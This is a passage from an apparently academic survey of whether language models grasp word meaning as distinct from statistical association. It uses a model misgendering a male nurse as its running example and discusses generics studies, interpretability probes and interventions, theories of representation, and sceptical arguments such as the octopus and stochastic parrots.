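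For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a word such as "airplanes" and a property such as "have wings". Principled properties were closer to their words, but the difference largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for prevalence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead rated the "because" statements on the same scale people used. After the same control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property (t = 2.05, where values below about 2 could easily be chance), while GPT-4's separated them clearly (t = 5.18).

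The method changed along with the models, so these results may not show steady progress. A cosine is a single number for how closely two expressions are related, so it cannot also record what kind of relation they have. "Hot" and "cold", for example, are closely related but opposite in meaning. The older models might have contained information that the cosine missed, and GPT-4 might have failed a cosine test. The study does show that a model trained mainly to predict text can learn to sort these statements much as people do. Resnik's claim that such models have no basis for telling meaning from association is too strong if it covers what they can do when asked.

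### How common, how distinctive and how characteristic

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, used the same prompts for twelve models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, two reasoning models of 2026. They began with a formula that other researchers had fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C)$$

Here *A* is how acceptable a generic is, from −3 to 3. *P* is the prevalence of the property, from 0 to 100. *C* is its cue validity, which measures how strongly the property points to the kind, from −3 to 3. Few lions have manes compared with the number that have tails, but an animal with a mane is quite likely to be a lion. The following values of *P* and *C* for nurses are invented, with other workers as the comparison:

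| Statement | *P* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses care for patients | 95 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Nurses wear scrubs | 85 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Nurses are female | 87 | −2 | 1.1 |

"Nurses are female" scores lowest because most working women are not nurses, so being female is weak evidence that someone is a nurse. The same pattern appears in text, where "she" occurs with all sorts of occupations and "patient" with only a few. The data therefore link "nurse" to "she" and to "hospital" in less similar ways than Resnik suggests. But wearing scrubs scores almost as high as caring for patients, so prevalence and cue validity together are still not enough to identify what belongs to the meaning of "nurse".

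The models weighed prevalence against cue validity much as people do, though less clearly. Abassy and colleagues then had them rate how characteristic each property is of its kind on a seven-point scale. All twelve rated the principled properties higher on average, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. The hardest comparison was between statements like "ducks lay eggs" and statements like "cars have radios". People had judged the duck-type properties slightly less common than the car-type ones (69 against 74 per cent), so a model that followed prevalence would rate the car-type properties higher. When each model's own prevalence estimates were controlled for, seven of the twelve still rated the duck-type properties as significantly more characteristic. The two reasoning models had the largest gaps, of more than three points. However, each type had only twelve statements, and the prompt explained what "characteristic"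 means, which gave the models part of the answer.

The models also used this information when they judged whether a generic was acceptable. Most Canadians are right-handed, yet most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians. "Nurses are female" is similar, since nearly nine in ten American nurses are female, but the models may not treat it the same way. Abassy and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to generics about social groups, where stereotypes could interfere most.

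### What a rating does not settle

Suppose a chatbot gives "because they are nurses, nurses are female" a rating of −3, definitely false. The rating shows that the chatbot can separate the stereotype from the word's meaning when a question draws attention to the stereotype, but it may not do so when it ranks job applicants or picks a pronoun for Tom. The rating also doesn't show whether the chatbot learned to do this from ordinary sentences about nurses, from essays about stereotypes, or from raters who penalised sexist answers in post-training.

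This is why Resnik wants more than overt answers. He argues that confidence in a system's safety should rest partly on understanding how the system works, as it does with a new drug. Without that understanding, he expects developers to fix one bias after another and never know which biases remain. This demand is reasonable but strict, because by the same standard we would know little about what people mean either. He responds to the comparison with people by arguing that we have long experience of human bias and know roughly what to expect.

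Two studies partly meet the demand. Abassy and colleagues looked at the hidden states of six small models, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They found a direction in these numbers that tracked how characteristic a property was. They then pushed the hidden state along this direction while the model processed a different question, about whether a generic was acceptable. The acceptability rating rose in all six models, by between 0.18 and 1.52 points per unit of push, while a push in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. Information about what is characteristic therefore seems able to affect another judgement, rather than appearing only in response to a question about it.

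Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B definitions and asked it for the word each one defined. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact word for 89 per cent of the definitions. They also compared the model's hidden states with SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people rated for how alike the two things are, not how often they go together. "Coast" and "shore" score high, and "clothes" and "closet" score low, so a system that recorded only which words go together should do badly. The similarities between the model's hidden states correlated with the ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older embedding program. Neither experiment tested whether a model keeps gender out of its inferences about nurses.

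### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Researchers can also avoid relying on overt answers by comparing the probabilities a model gives to sentences. A male nurse may be rare in an old novel, but the meanings of the words rule out a nurse who is a Tuesday. Both descriptions are infrequent in text, so a model that only tracked frequency might not distinguish the unusual one from the nonsensical one.

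In 2023, Carina Kauf and others compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which use the same words but swap who does what. Models generally gave the impossible version a lower probability. They were less reliable when both events were possible and one was merely unlikely.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, suspected that typical events had made the earlier tests too easy. They used sentences with interchangeable endings, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…":

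| Ending | Possible? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes, and typical | yes |
| patient | yes, but unusual | yes |
| guest | yes, but unusual | no |
| medication | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no |

Thirty-five base models did well when choosing between "doctor" and "stamp", but every model tested scored at or below chance when choosing between "guest" and "medication". This means that each gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The pattern was the same in Mandarin. In a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), accuracy on this comparison never rose above chance at any size or point in training.

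These predictions clearly depended more on words' usual associations than on what is possible. Writing "she" for a nurse called Tom is the same kind of error. But a sentence's probability depends on everything that makes it likely to appear in text, including its topic and how common its words are. "Guest" may get a low probability because guests seldom come up in passages about medicine, and not because the model represents guests as less capable of discovery than pills.

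Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result without that conflict. They wrote 70 sets of phrases, each with four kinds of ending. In one set, someone bakes a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). Baking in a freezer conflicts with the laws of physics, while baking in a sigh conflicts with what "bake" and "inside" can apply to, so the contrast comes close to the distinction between fact and meaning that Quine questioned. People sorted the phrases consistently, but they rated the impossible and inconceivable events as equally close to zero in likelihood. Probabilities from five models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families did separate the two. Those from a program without a neural network did not, which suggests that simple statistics of word sequences are not enough.

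Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace the idea that statistics could capture such restrictions partly to Resnik, who proposed in the 1990s to use statistical associations to define the restrictions a verb places on its objects. It is a little surprising that he now gives distributional learning so little credit for distinguishing kinds of fact, though a verb's restrictions are much simpler than prejudice about nurses.

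Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, returned to the sentences on which probabilities had failed, and looked at hidden states instead. They took pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as an improbable one and an inconceivable one, and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop of each. Subtracting one state from the other and averaging over *n* pairs gives a direction:

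$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

To classify a new pair, they checked which of its two hidden states lay further along this direction. They derived the directions from phrases like the ones about baking and tested them on other collections, in which sentences were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons. One collection included pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence ending in "microscope", which makes no sense but is related to the topic. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as probabilities did, including on these misleading pairs, but smaller models did worse.

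The larger models therefore contained information about what is possible, but their predictions did not reliably reflect it. Similarly, a model that writes "she" for Tom might represent him as a man in its hidden state but still predict the pronoun usually associated with "nurse".

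## Looking inside the model for the source of an error

When a model writes "she" about a nurse called Tom, it may have encoded the wrong gender or failed to use the right one. Researchers can try to find out which by reading and altering the model's hidden states. But to call a hidden state wrong, they need to know what it is supposed to be about, a question philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

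### The frog and the bee

Under a simple causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it, which leaves no room for error. Millière and Buckner explain why with the example of a frog that has nerve cells that fire when a fly passes, and then shoots out its tongue. If the cells sometimes fire at a bee, we would naturally say that the frog mistook the bee for a fly. But under the causal theory, the cells are about flies or bees, so the frog made no mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, credit this objection to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem.

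Language models raise the same problem. A pattern of activity might appear whenever a text describes a woman, and also whenever it describes a nurse. If the pattern appears for Tom, we can't tell from a list of its causes whether the network has wrongly marked him as a woman or rightly marked him as "a woman or a nurse".

The philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information doesn't settle the question either. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that for Dretske a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state and the right background conditions, the probability that it is true is 1. So a state that carried the information that Tom is a woman couldn't occur if Tom were a man. Because representations can be false and information of this kind can't, representing something must involve more than carrying information about it.

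Dretske and Ruth Millikan used function to explain how a state can be in error. On their theories, a state represents what its function is to indicate, or to help the animal respond to, and it has that function because of its history. Frogs that snapped at dark specks survived because enough of the specks were flies. The response of a frog's cells to a bee is therefore an error, even if bees set them off every time.

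History may not determine the content exactly. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, says that the frog's habit persisted because the specks were flies, or nutritious objects. A bee that the frog could digest would be an error under the first description but a success under the second.

A state can also have a function and perform it badly. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. By the same reasoning, a state that marks almost every nurse as a woman could still be a representation of gender.

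The best-known objection to these theories comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a human being. This "Swampman" has no history, so on Millikan's theory none of its brain states are about anything, even though its brain works just like ours. Nicholas Shea replies that the copy's states would acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. Landau and Keren find this reply useful for language models, which did not evolve but have been trained extensively.

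In the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve complain that most research on the insides of models does not handle the problem of error.

### Reading a state and changing it

Most theories in this family hold that an internal state represents a person's gender only if it carries information about that gender and the system uses that information.

Researchers test for information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's hidden states. They run the network on many sentences about people whose gender they know, record the hidden state at a chosen word and layer, and train the probe to predict the gender from it. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the state carries the information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this exact. With *Z* for the gender and *h*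 for the hidden state, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the gender before one looks at the state, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. The probe's average penalty on new sentences, calculated like a language model's own training penalty, is on average at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. If half the sentences are about men, the initial uncertainty is 0.69. A probe with an average penalty of 0.20 then indicates that the state carries at least 0.49 of that.

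A network may carry information that it never uses. Researchers test whether a network uses information by intervening, which means changing its internal state as it runs and observing the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and others erased the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

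Another of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the position of the pieces from its hidden states. When researchers altered a hidden state to change one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network was evidently using an internal representation that worked like a board.

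Harding adds two safeguards. The intervention must leave other information intact, and the output must change as expected. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent after "the man with the children". If erasing the subject's grammatical number leaves "is" and "are" at 50 per cent each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99 per cent, the researchers have damaged something else.

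### Correcting Tom's gender

Millière and Buckner combine these tests into a diagnostic for errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher first uses a probe to check whether the hidden state encodes the subject as plural. If it does, the researcher changes that value to singular, leaves the rest of the state unchanged, and runs the remainder of the network. If the verb is now singular, the model probably made the error because it had encoded the subject as plural.

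We can apply this to the text "Tom was the only nurse on the ward that night. I asked the nurse a question, and". Suppose that a model gives "she" a probability of 0.70 and "he" 0.30. A probe trained on other sentences reads the hidden state at the second "nurse" and gives "man" a probability of only 0.08. The researchers then move the state towards "man". In Harding's terms this counts as a correction if it brings the probe's reading closer to the truth:

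$$D\big(p\,\|\,g(h')\big) < D\big(p\,\|\,g(h)\big)$$

Here *p* is the true answer, *h* and *h′* are the states before and after the change, *g* is the probe, and *D* is the KL divergence. The true answer gives "man" a probability of 1 for Tom, so the divergence starts at ln(1/0.08), or 2.53. If the probe gives "man" 0.95 after the change, the divergence falls to 0.05.

Probes for other properties, such as occupation, should give nearly the same readings after the change as before. If the change also turned "nurse" into "doctor" inside the network, the model might well write "he", but only because it was now applying a stereotype about doctors instead of one about nurses.

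The model's next word, together with a second test in which the researchers erase the gender information altogether, can then distinguish three results. The figures are invented:

| Result | Probe's reading of "man" | "He" at first | "He" after setting the state to "man" | "He" after erasing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong internal state | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Right state, overridden | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
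| No usable state | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the error comes from a wrong internal state, the network has represented the nurse as a woman and used that representation to choose the pronoun. Correcting the representation then corrects the pronoun. In this case the network has misrepresented the nurse's gender, which is possible only if it represents gender at all.

When the network overrides a correct state, the state itself needs no correction. Erasing the gender from it makes the output worse, so the state was pushing towards "he", but something later in the network pushed harder towards "she". Millière and Buckner describe a similar conflict in logic problems. A 2025 study by Kim and others found that models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that knowledge about the world stored elsewhere in the network can override it. The model then fails to use information it has,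 much as when a fact is stored in the model but missing from its output.

If there is no usable state, the word "nurse" may just have triggered "she". The same is true if the probe can read "man" from the state but neither intervention changes the output, because the network then contains the information without using it. Harding insists on distinguishing this case from misrepresentation, but a reader who sees only the pronoun cannot tell the two apart.

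The result will depend on which words and layers researchers test. A network might encode Tom's gender correctly at the word "Tom" but lose it before reaching "nurse", so they have to repeat the test at several points. They also have to consider the size of the intervention. A large enough change towards "man" could produce "he" whatever had caused the error, so what the network encoded before the intervention matters as much as whether the intervention corrects the output. Harding suggests comparing the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

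Papers also disagree about how much misrepresentation explains. *Operationalising Representation* makes the possibility of misrepresentation a third criterion, on the grounds that correct representations explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task. For example, a model that represented every nurse as a woman would choose the right pronoun for most of the nurses it read about. This is a fair objection to making error part of the definition, but it does not weaken the diagnostic, which is used to find the cause of a particular failure.

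### Gender bias inside real models

Jesse Vig and colleagues carried out the best-known early study of this kind in 2020, on GPT-2. They gave the model openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared its probabilities for "he" and "she". They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and recorded the value of each part of the network. Finally, they ran the original opening again with one part set to its recorded value. If "he" became more likely relative to "she", that part helped to pass on the stereotype.

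In an invented example, the probability after "The nurse said that" is 0.20 for "he" and 0.60 for "she", a ratio of one to three. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to ten to one, which is thirty times as high. The total effect is the proportional increase, 29. If changing a single part of the network raises the ratio only to one to two, the effect through that part is 0.5. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found the effect concentrated in a small part of the network.

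That is good evidence that GPT-2 used those parts to choose a pronoun, but not evidence of misrepresentation. "The nurse said that" leaves the nurse's gender open, so "she" is an acceptable continuation.

In later work, researchers intervene on smaller, more interpretable units called features. To find them, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very long list. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the 34-million-unit autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

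In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used such features to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They had trained the classifier on a language model's hidden states to tell nurses from professors, using biographies in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. It relied heavily on gender. They inspected the features behind its decisions and switched off those that concerned gender, and the classifier became much better at recognising occupation on a balanced set of biographies. At least in that model, the representations of gender and occupation were separable, which is hard to reconcile with the old claim that removing the bias must damage the meaning.

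*Natural Language Counterfactuals through Representation Surgery* (2024) also edits gender inside a model and uses the edited states to generate altered biographies. Classifiers trained to predict professions from both the original and altered biographies showed less gender bias than classifiers trained on the originals alone.

These three studies show that researchers can find and change gender information inside a model, so the test on Tom is feasible. However, none of them runs the whole diagnostic on a nurse whom the text has already identified as a man. Until someone runs it on a given model, a wrong pronoun from that model could fit any of the three rows of the table.

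### Tracking the world or tracking the text

If the correction works and the model writes "he", the state's function might have been to track the gender of the person described, or only to track which pronoun tends to come next. The difference hardly matters for Tom. After a text that calls the nurse Tom, "he" is both correct and more likely, so a state that pushes towards "she" fails at either function.

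Suppose women make up a larger share of the nurses in the training text than in the workforce. An internal state of the model that matches the text is accurate if its function is to predict text, but inaccurate if its function is to track the workforce. Whether this stereotype is a misrepresentation therefore depends on what function training gave the state.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but "Warsaw" remains the most probable next word. Pretraining would not penalise that answer, because it compares the model's predictions only with text. Williams concludes that the task of a purely pretrained model is to produce probable text.

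Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give a model a function directed at the world. They distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate functions it serves by doing so. When human raters rank replies partly by whether they are true, training rewards the model for matching the facts. If the finished model then produces a false statement, it has failed to perform one of its functions, and so it misrepresents.

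Their argument does not require the model to have met a nurse. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A model's training text similarly connects its states to the world through the people who wrote the text. Williams is more doubtful about this link because people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional.

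Training on pictures doesn't automatically give a system the function either. CLIP, an older system, learned to match images with captions, and Mollo and Millière don't regard that goal as directed at the world. By their account, a text-only chatbot that raters have trained to be truthful could represent nurses, while a system that has processed thousands of photographs of nurses might not.

This argument is weakest in its reliance on raters, who can reward only what they believe to be true and tend to prefer familiar text. If most of them think of nurses as women, they will not mark down a reply that exaggerates the proportion of nurses who are women. It may then be unclear whether training selects for replies that are true or for replies that convince raters, which is the disjunction problem again. Mollo and Millière could answer that the instructions ask raters to judge truth, and that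 raters mark down false replies often enough for truth to explain part of what the model learned. That seems right for facts that raters can check, but it is much less clear for a stereotype they share.

Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers would adjust the layout of a model's hidden states to match the world more closely, then adjust it to match the statistics of text instead, and compare the effects on performance. The experiment needs cases where the world and the statistics of text differ. For example, text may link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could also use occupations in which the share of women in text is far from the share in the workforce. For a pretrained model, performance means predicting probable words, and for a model trained on human feedback it means giving true answers. A pretrained model might still depend on a match with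 the world if it used facts as a step towards predicting what people write.

A 2023 experiment by Chen and others came close to this. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the hidden states of two models. Pushing the states away from the correct location made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them towards it helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored both models on whether their answers were true, although neither had been trained on human feedback, and that they never tried pushing the states towards the statistics of text instead.

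Even a clear result would not satisfy some philosophers. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is interested in states whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. In Wu's view, the main theories, including those based on function, assume a system that already represents and cannot explain how it began to. If so, we cannot use them to determine whether a language model has ever begun to represent. This standard is demanding, but Wu accepts weaker notions of representation as legitimate for other purposes, and the diagnostic needs only a weaker notion.

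### What a probe cannot prove

Belinkov (2021) emphasises in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training sentences as well as on the network. A powerful probe might itself learn that Tom is a man's name, and so identify the gender even if the network encodes only the name. Researchers often use very simple probes for this reason.

The choice of sentences can also skew the result. If nearly all the nurses in them are women, a probe for gender may be detecting occupation instead. It will then label Tom a woman even if the network has encoded him as a man, and the diagnostic will report an internal error that doesn't exist. A fair test needs many male nurses and female plumbers, so that gender and occupation vary independently.

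Probes for truth have failed in this way. Millière and Buckner report an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes learned to tell true statements from false ones, but then did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements. Researchers could test a gender probe on sentences such as "The nurse is not a woman" before trusting its readings.

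The larger a model is, the more spurious correlations are possible between its activity and a given property, as Gröger and others proved in a 2026 paper that Landau and Keren discuss. The paper was about claims that different models come to organise information in the same way, and much of the apparent similarity disappeared once Gröger and others corrected for this effect. Features from sparse autoencoders have a related weakness, since even the one for the Golden Gate Bridge can respond to other bridges.

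Interventions remove some of these doubts, but they have limits too. Williams describes a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found a change to the hidden state that turned a country's name into its capital's. The change worked for many countries but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. An intervention may therefore fail to correct an error even when the hidden state contributed to it, because the researchers chose the wrong change.

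Even a successful repair does not establish what the state is about. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content must pass, not as part of what gives a state its content, and Millière and Buckner follow him. On their account, the diagnostic can show that a state led to "she" and that changing it leads to "he". Calling the original state a mistake about Tom also requires accepting a theory on which the state's function is to track his gender. Someone who thought that a state is about whatever causes it could accept every measurement and still say that the network had correctly detected "a woman or a nurse".

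## Arguments that statistical error counts against meaning

Someone who sees a chatbot write "she" for a nurse called Tom might argue like this:

1. The model chose the word that usually goes with "nurse", although the text called for a different one.
2. A system that grasped what the text meant would not have done that.
3. So the model does not grasp meaning.

The second premise is doubtful, because people who know what "nurse" means make such slips too. The best-known sceptics mostly don't rely on it. They argue from how models learn or from what models lack, and much of what they say would apply equally to a model with no biases. The main exception is an argument by the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus, in which patterned errors can count as evidence that a model doesn't grasp meaning.

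### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

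The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages about ropes and nails used to get that reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no way to connect the word "sticks" with the objects it refers to.

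The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression (its sounds or marks) and something outside language, namely what speakers use the expression to communicate.
2. A language model's training text contains only form.
3. Form alone does not provide enough information to learn the relation.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

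None of the premises in Bender and Koller's octopus argument concerns error. An octopus that reproduced the islanders' habits exactly, without favouring common phrases any more than they did, would still know only one side of the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent. Bender and Koller do predict that any such system will fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". When they asked GPT-2 for help with a bear attack, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" The answer is useless, but one odd reply doesn't show a statistical bias.

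A chatbot of 2026 would give the islander sensible advice. This does not directly refute the argument, which covers only systems that learn from predicting text, because current chatbots also learn from human ratings and often from pictures. Someone who accepts all three premises would not be convinced even by an octopus that gave excellent advice after reading thousands of accounts of bear attacks. But such an octopus would make the third premise harder to believe, because it would have learned from form alone how to be useful in a world it had never seen. Some philosophers reject that premise on the separate grounds that words in the training text already refer to things and a model might inherit that reference.

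### No intention, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a stronger conclusion from two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had the right kind of intention.
2. Language models cannot have such intentions.
3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. They think most people would still judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the equipment. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat the sentence was about. They argue that the same holds for pronouns, for words like "tall", and ultimately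 for every word, because any string of marks could belong to many possible languages. The intention need not be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

To support the second premise, they argue that a model breaks text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and that it assigns "bat" the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. The second point is true only of the numbers a model starts with, because later layers revise them to fit the context. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point to strong evidence that models encode different senses of a word separately and select among them.

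Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a model can tell two uses apart without knowing what either is about. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would learn the same weights as one trained on English texts. In practice, what words mean affects what people write. If "nurse" meant "plumber", people would stop writing that nurses work in hospitals, unless "hospital" and many other words changed their meanings to match. The example shows at most that a network's weights alone do not determine what its words are about, and many philosophers hold the same view of brains.

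Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention error only once in this argument, which would be just as strong without that remark. They say that a model may answer the same question truly on one occasion and with a "hallucination" on another, and they count this as one of several signs that no belief lies behind the answer.

Their conclusion makes it hard to argue from error, because if "she answered it patiently" has no meaning, it cannot be a false statement about Tom. They can say only that the sentence would be false on its most natural interpretation. They compare such output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. A passer-by reads the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they call what the passer-by finds "ersatz meaning".

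### What the parrots paper claims about bias

Emily Bender, who also put forward the octopus argument, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Timnit Gebru and others. The paper argues that language models are biased and that they understand nothing. It supports each claim separately, though a reader could easily take the first as evidence for the second.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traces bias mainly to the training text. GPT-2, for example, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Developers then filter such collections in ways that can remove even more of what minorities write. One filter dropped every page containing any of about 400 words, most related to sex, and so probably removed many pages by and for gay and transgender people.

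*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gives two other reasons for thinking that language models lack understanding. The first is the octopus paper's argument that training text contains only form. The second involves errors other than stereotypes. Models had done well on tests of understanding by picking up accidental clues in the questions, and they did much worse when researchers removed the clues. For example, Bender and Koller describe how BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments but fell to chance when researchers added versions with one part negated. This is good evidence that BERT's high score did not reflect the ability the test was meant to measure, but much weaker evidence about later models, which would need their own tests.

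The two claims come together in an argument about harm:

1. Models pick up biases from their training text and can amplify them.
2. They produce fluent text without understanding it.
3. People tend to read fluent text as if someone meant it.
4. So putting these models into wide use risks spreading the biases, because people will trust the text too much.

This argument's conclusion is about what happens to readers. It does not treat bias as evidence that models lack understanding, and bias would be poor evidence of that, since prejudiced people understand the language in which they express their prejudices. Resnik's argument about nurses goes in the opposite direction, from the claim that models cannot separate meaning from association to the conclusion that they will be biased.

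### From the training task to the trained system

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", any implicit beliefs they have must be about the statistical correlations between tokens. This is a clear example of the redescription fallacy, which here means assuming that a model's training task describes everything the model does.

Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this fallacy. The first is to ignore post-training, which rewards a model for things other than predicting the next word, such as being helpful or honest. The second is to treat the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Researchers usually have to study the trained network to find out how it predicts the next word.

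Not every argument from training commits this fallacy. Millière and Buckner accept that some limits can be known before training starts. For instance, mathematicians can prove that networks of a certain design cannot solve certain problems without changes to the design or to how people run them. The octopus argument is another exception, because it is about what the data contain. Anyone answering it has to show that text contains more information about meaning than Bender and Koller allow, or that meaning is not the relation they describe.

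### Titus's argument from the best explanation

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, asks which explanation best fits the behaviour of text predictors, rather than trying to prove that they cannot understand. She starts from what she calls the Functioning Criterion, which says that a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help to causally explain what it does. A system doesn't meet this condition just by containing numbers that happen to correlate with meanings. Someone who reads that Kim is a nurse and concludes that Kim works in healthcare does meet it, because the conclusion depends on what "nurse" means to them.

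Her argument runs as follows:

1. Semantic understanding requires behaviour that is best explained by sensitivity to meaning.
2. People use words in meaningful and regular ways, so where words occur in text correlates strongly with what they mean.
3. A system sensitive only to where words occur would therefore also produce text that looks meaningful.
4. This explanation is simpler than one that adds sensitivity to meaning, and the available evidence does not require the addition.
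5. So, until better evidence appears, we should conclude that language models lack semantic understanding.

Titus calls the simpler explanation the Statistical Hypothesis and its rival the Semantic Hypothesis. Her most detailed example is about an error. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. People tended to say that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

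In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in three embedding programs. He averaged the embeddings of the words in Linda's description, did the same for each answer, and took the answer at the smallest angle from the description. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this reproduces the mistake. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, the description is (1, 0), "feminist" is (0.8, 0.6), and "bank teller", treated as one word, is (0, 1). Averaging the last two gives (0.4, 0.8) for "feminist bank teller". The cosines with the description are then:

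| Answer | Cosine with the description |
|---|---|
| feminist | 0.80 |
| feminist bank teller | 0.45 |
| bank teller | 0.00 |

In the Linda problem, adding "feminist" to "bank teller" brings the phrase closer to the description of Linda, although adding a condition can never make something more probable. Bhatia took the match between the programs' answers and people's, both right and wrong, as a sign that similar embeddings might underlie human judgement. Titus replies that word statistics alone explain the result, because descriptions like Linda's occur more often near "feminist" than near "bank teller".

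She is right that sharing a human mistake does not show that a program shares human understanding. But the mistake doesn't count against understanding either, since people make it too. So the Linda case removes one argument for the Semantic Hypothesis but isn't an argument against it.

### When an error favours the Statistical Hypothesis

Titus sets aside most of the models' failures in a footnote, remarking that the Statistical Hypothesis explains them better too. That remark deserves more space because some failures are much more informative than the Linda case. These occur where the answer favored by word statistics differs from the one that fits the meaning, as when GPT-4 decoded "owl" as the more common word "own".

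Bayes' rule shows how much such an error should count. With *E* for the evidence,

$$\frac{P(\text{Statistical}\mid E)}{P(\text{Semantic}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid\text{Statistical})}{P(E\mid\text{Semantic})}\times\frac{P(\text{Statistical})}{P(\text{Semantic})}$$

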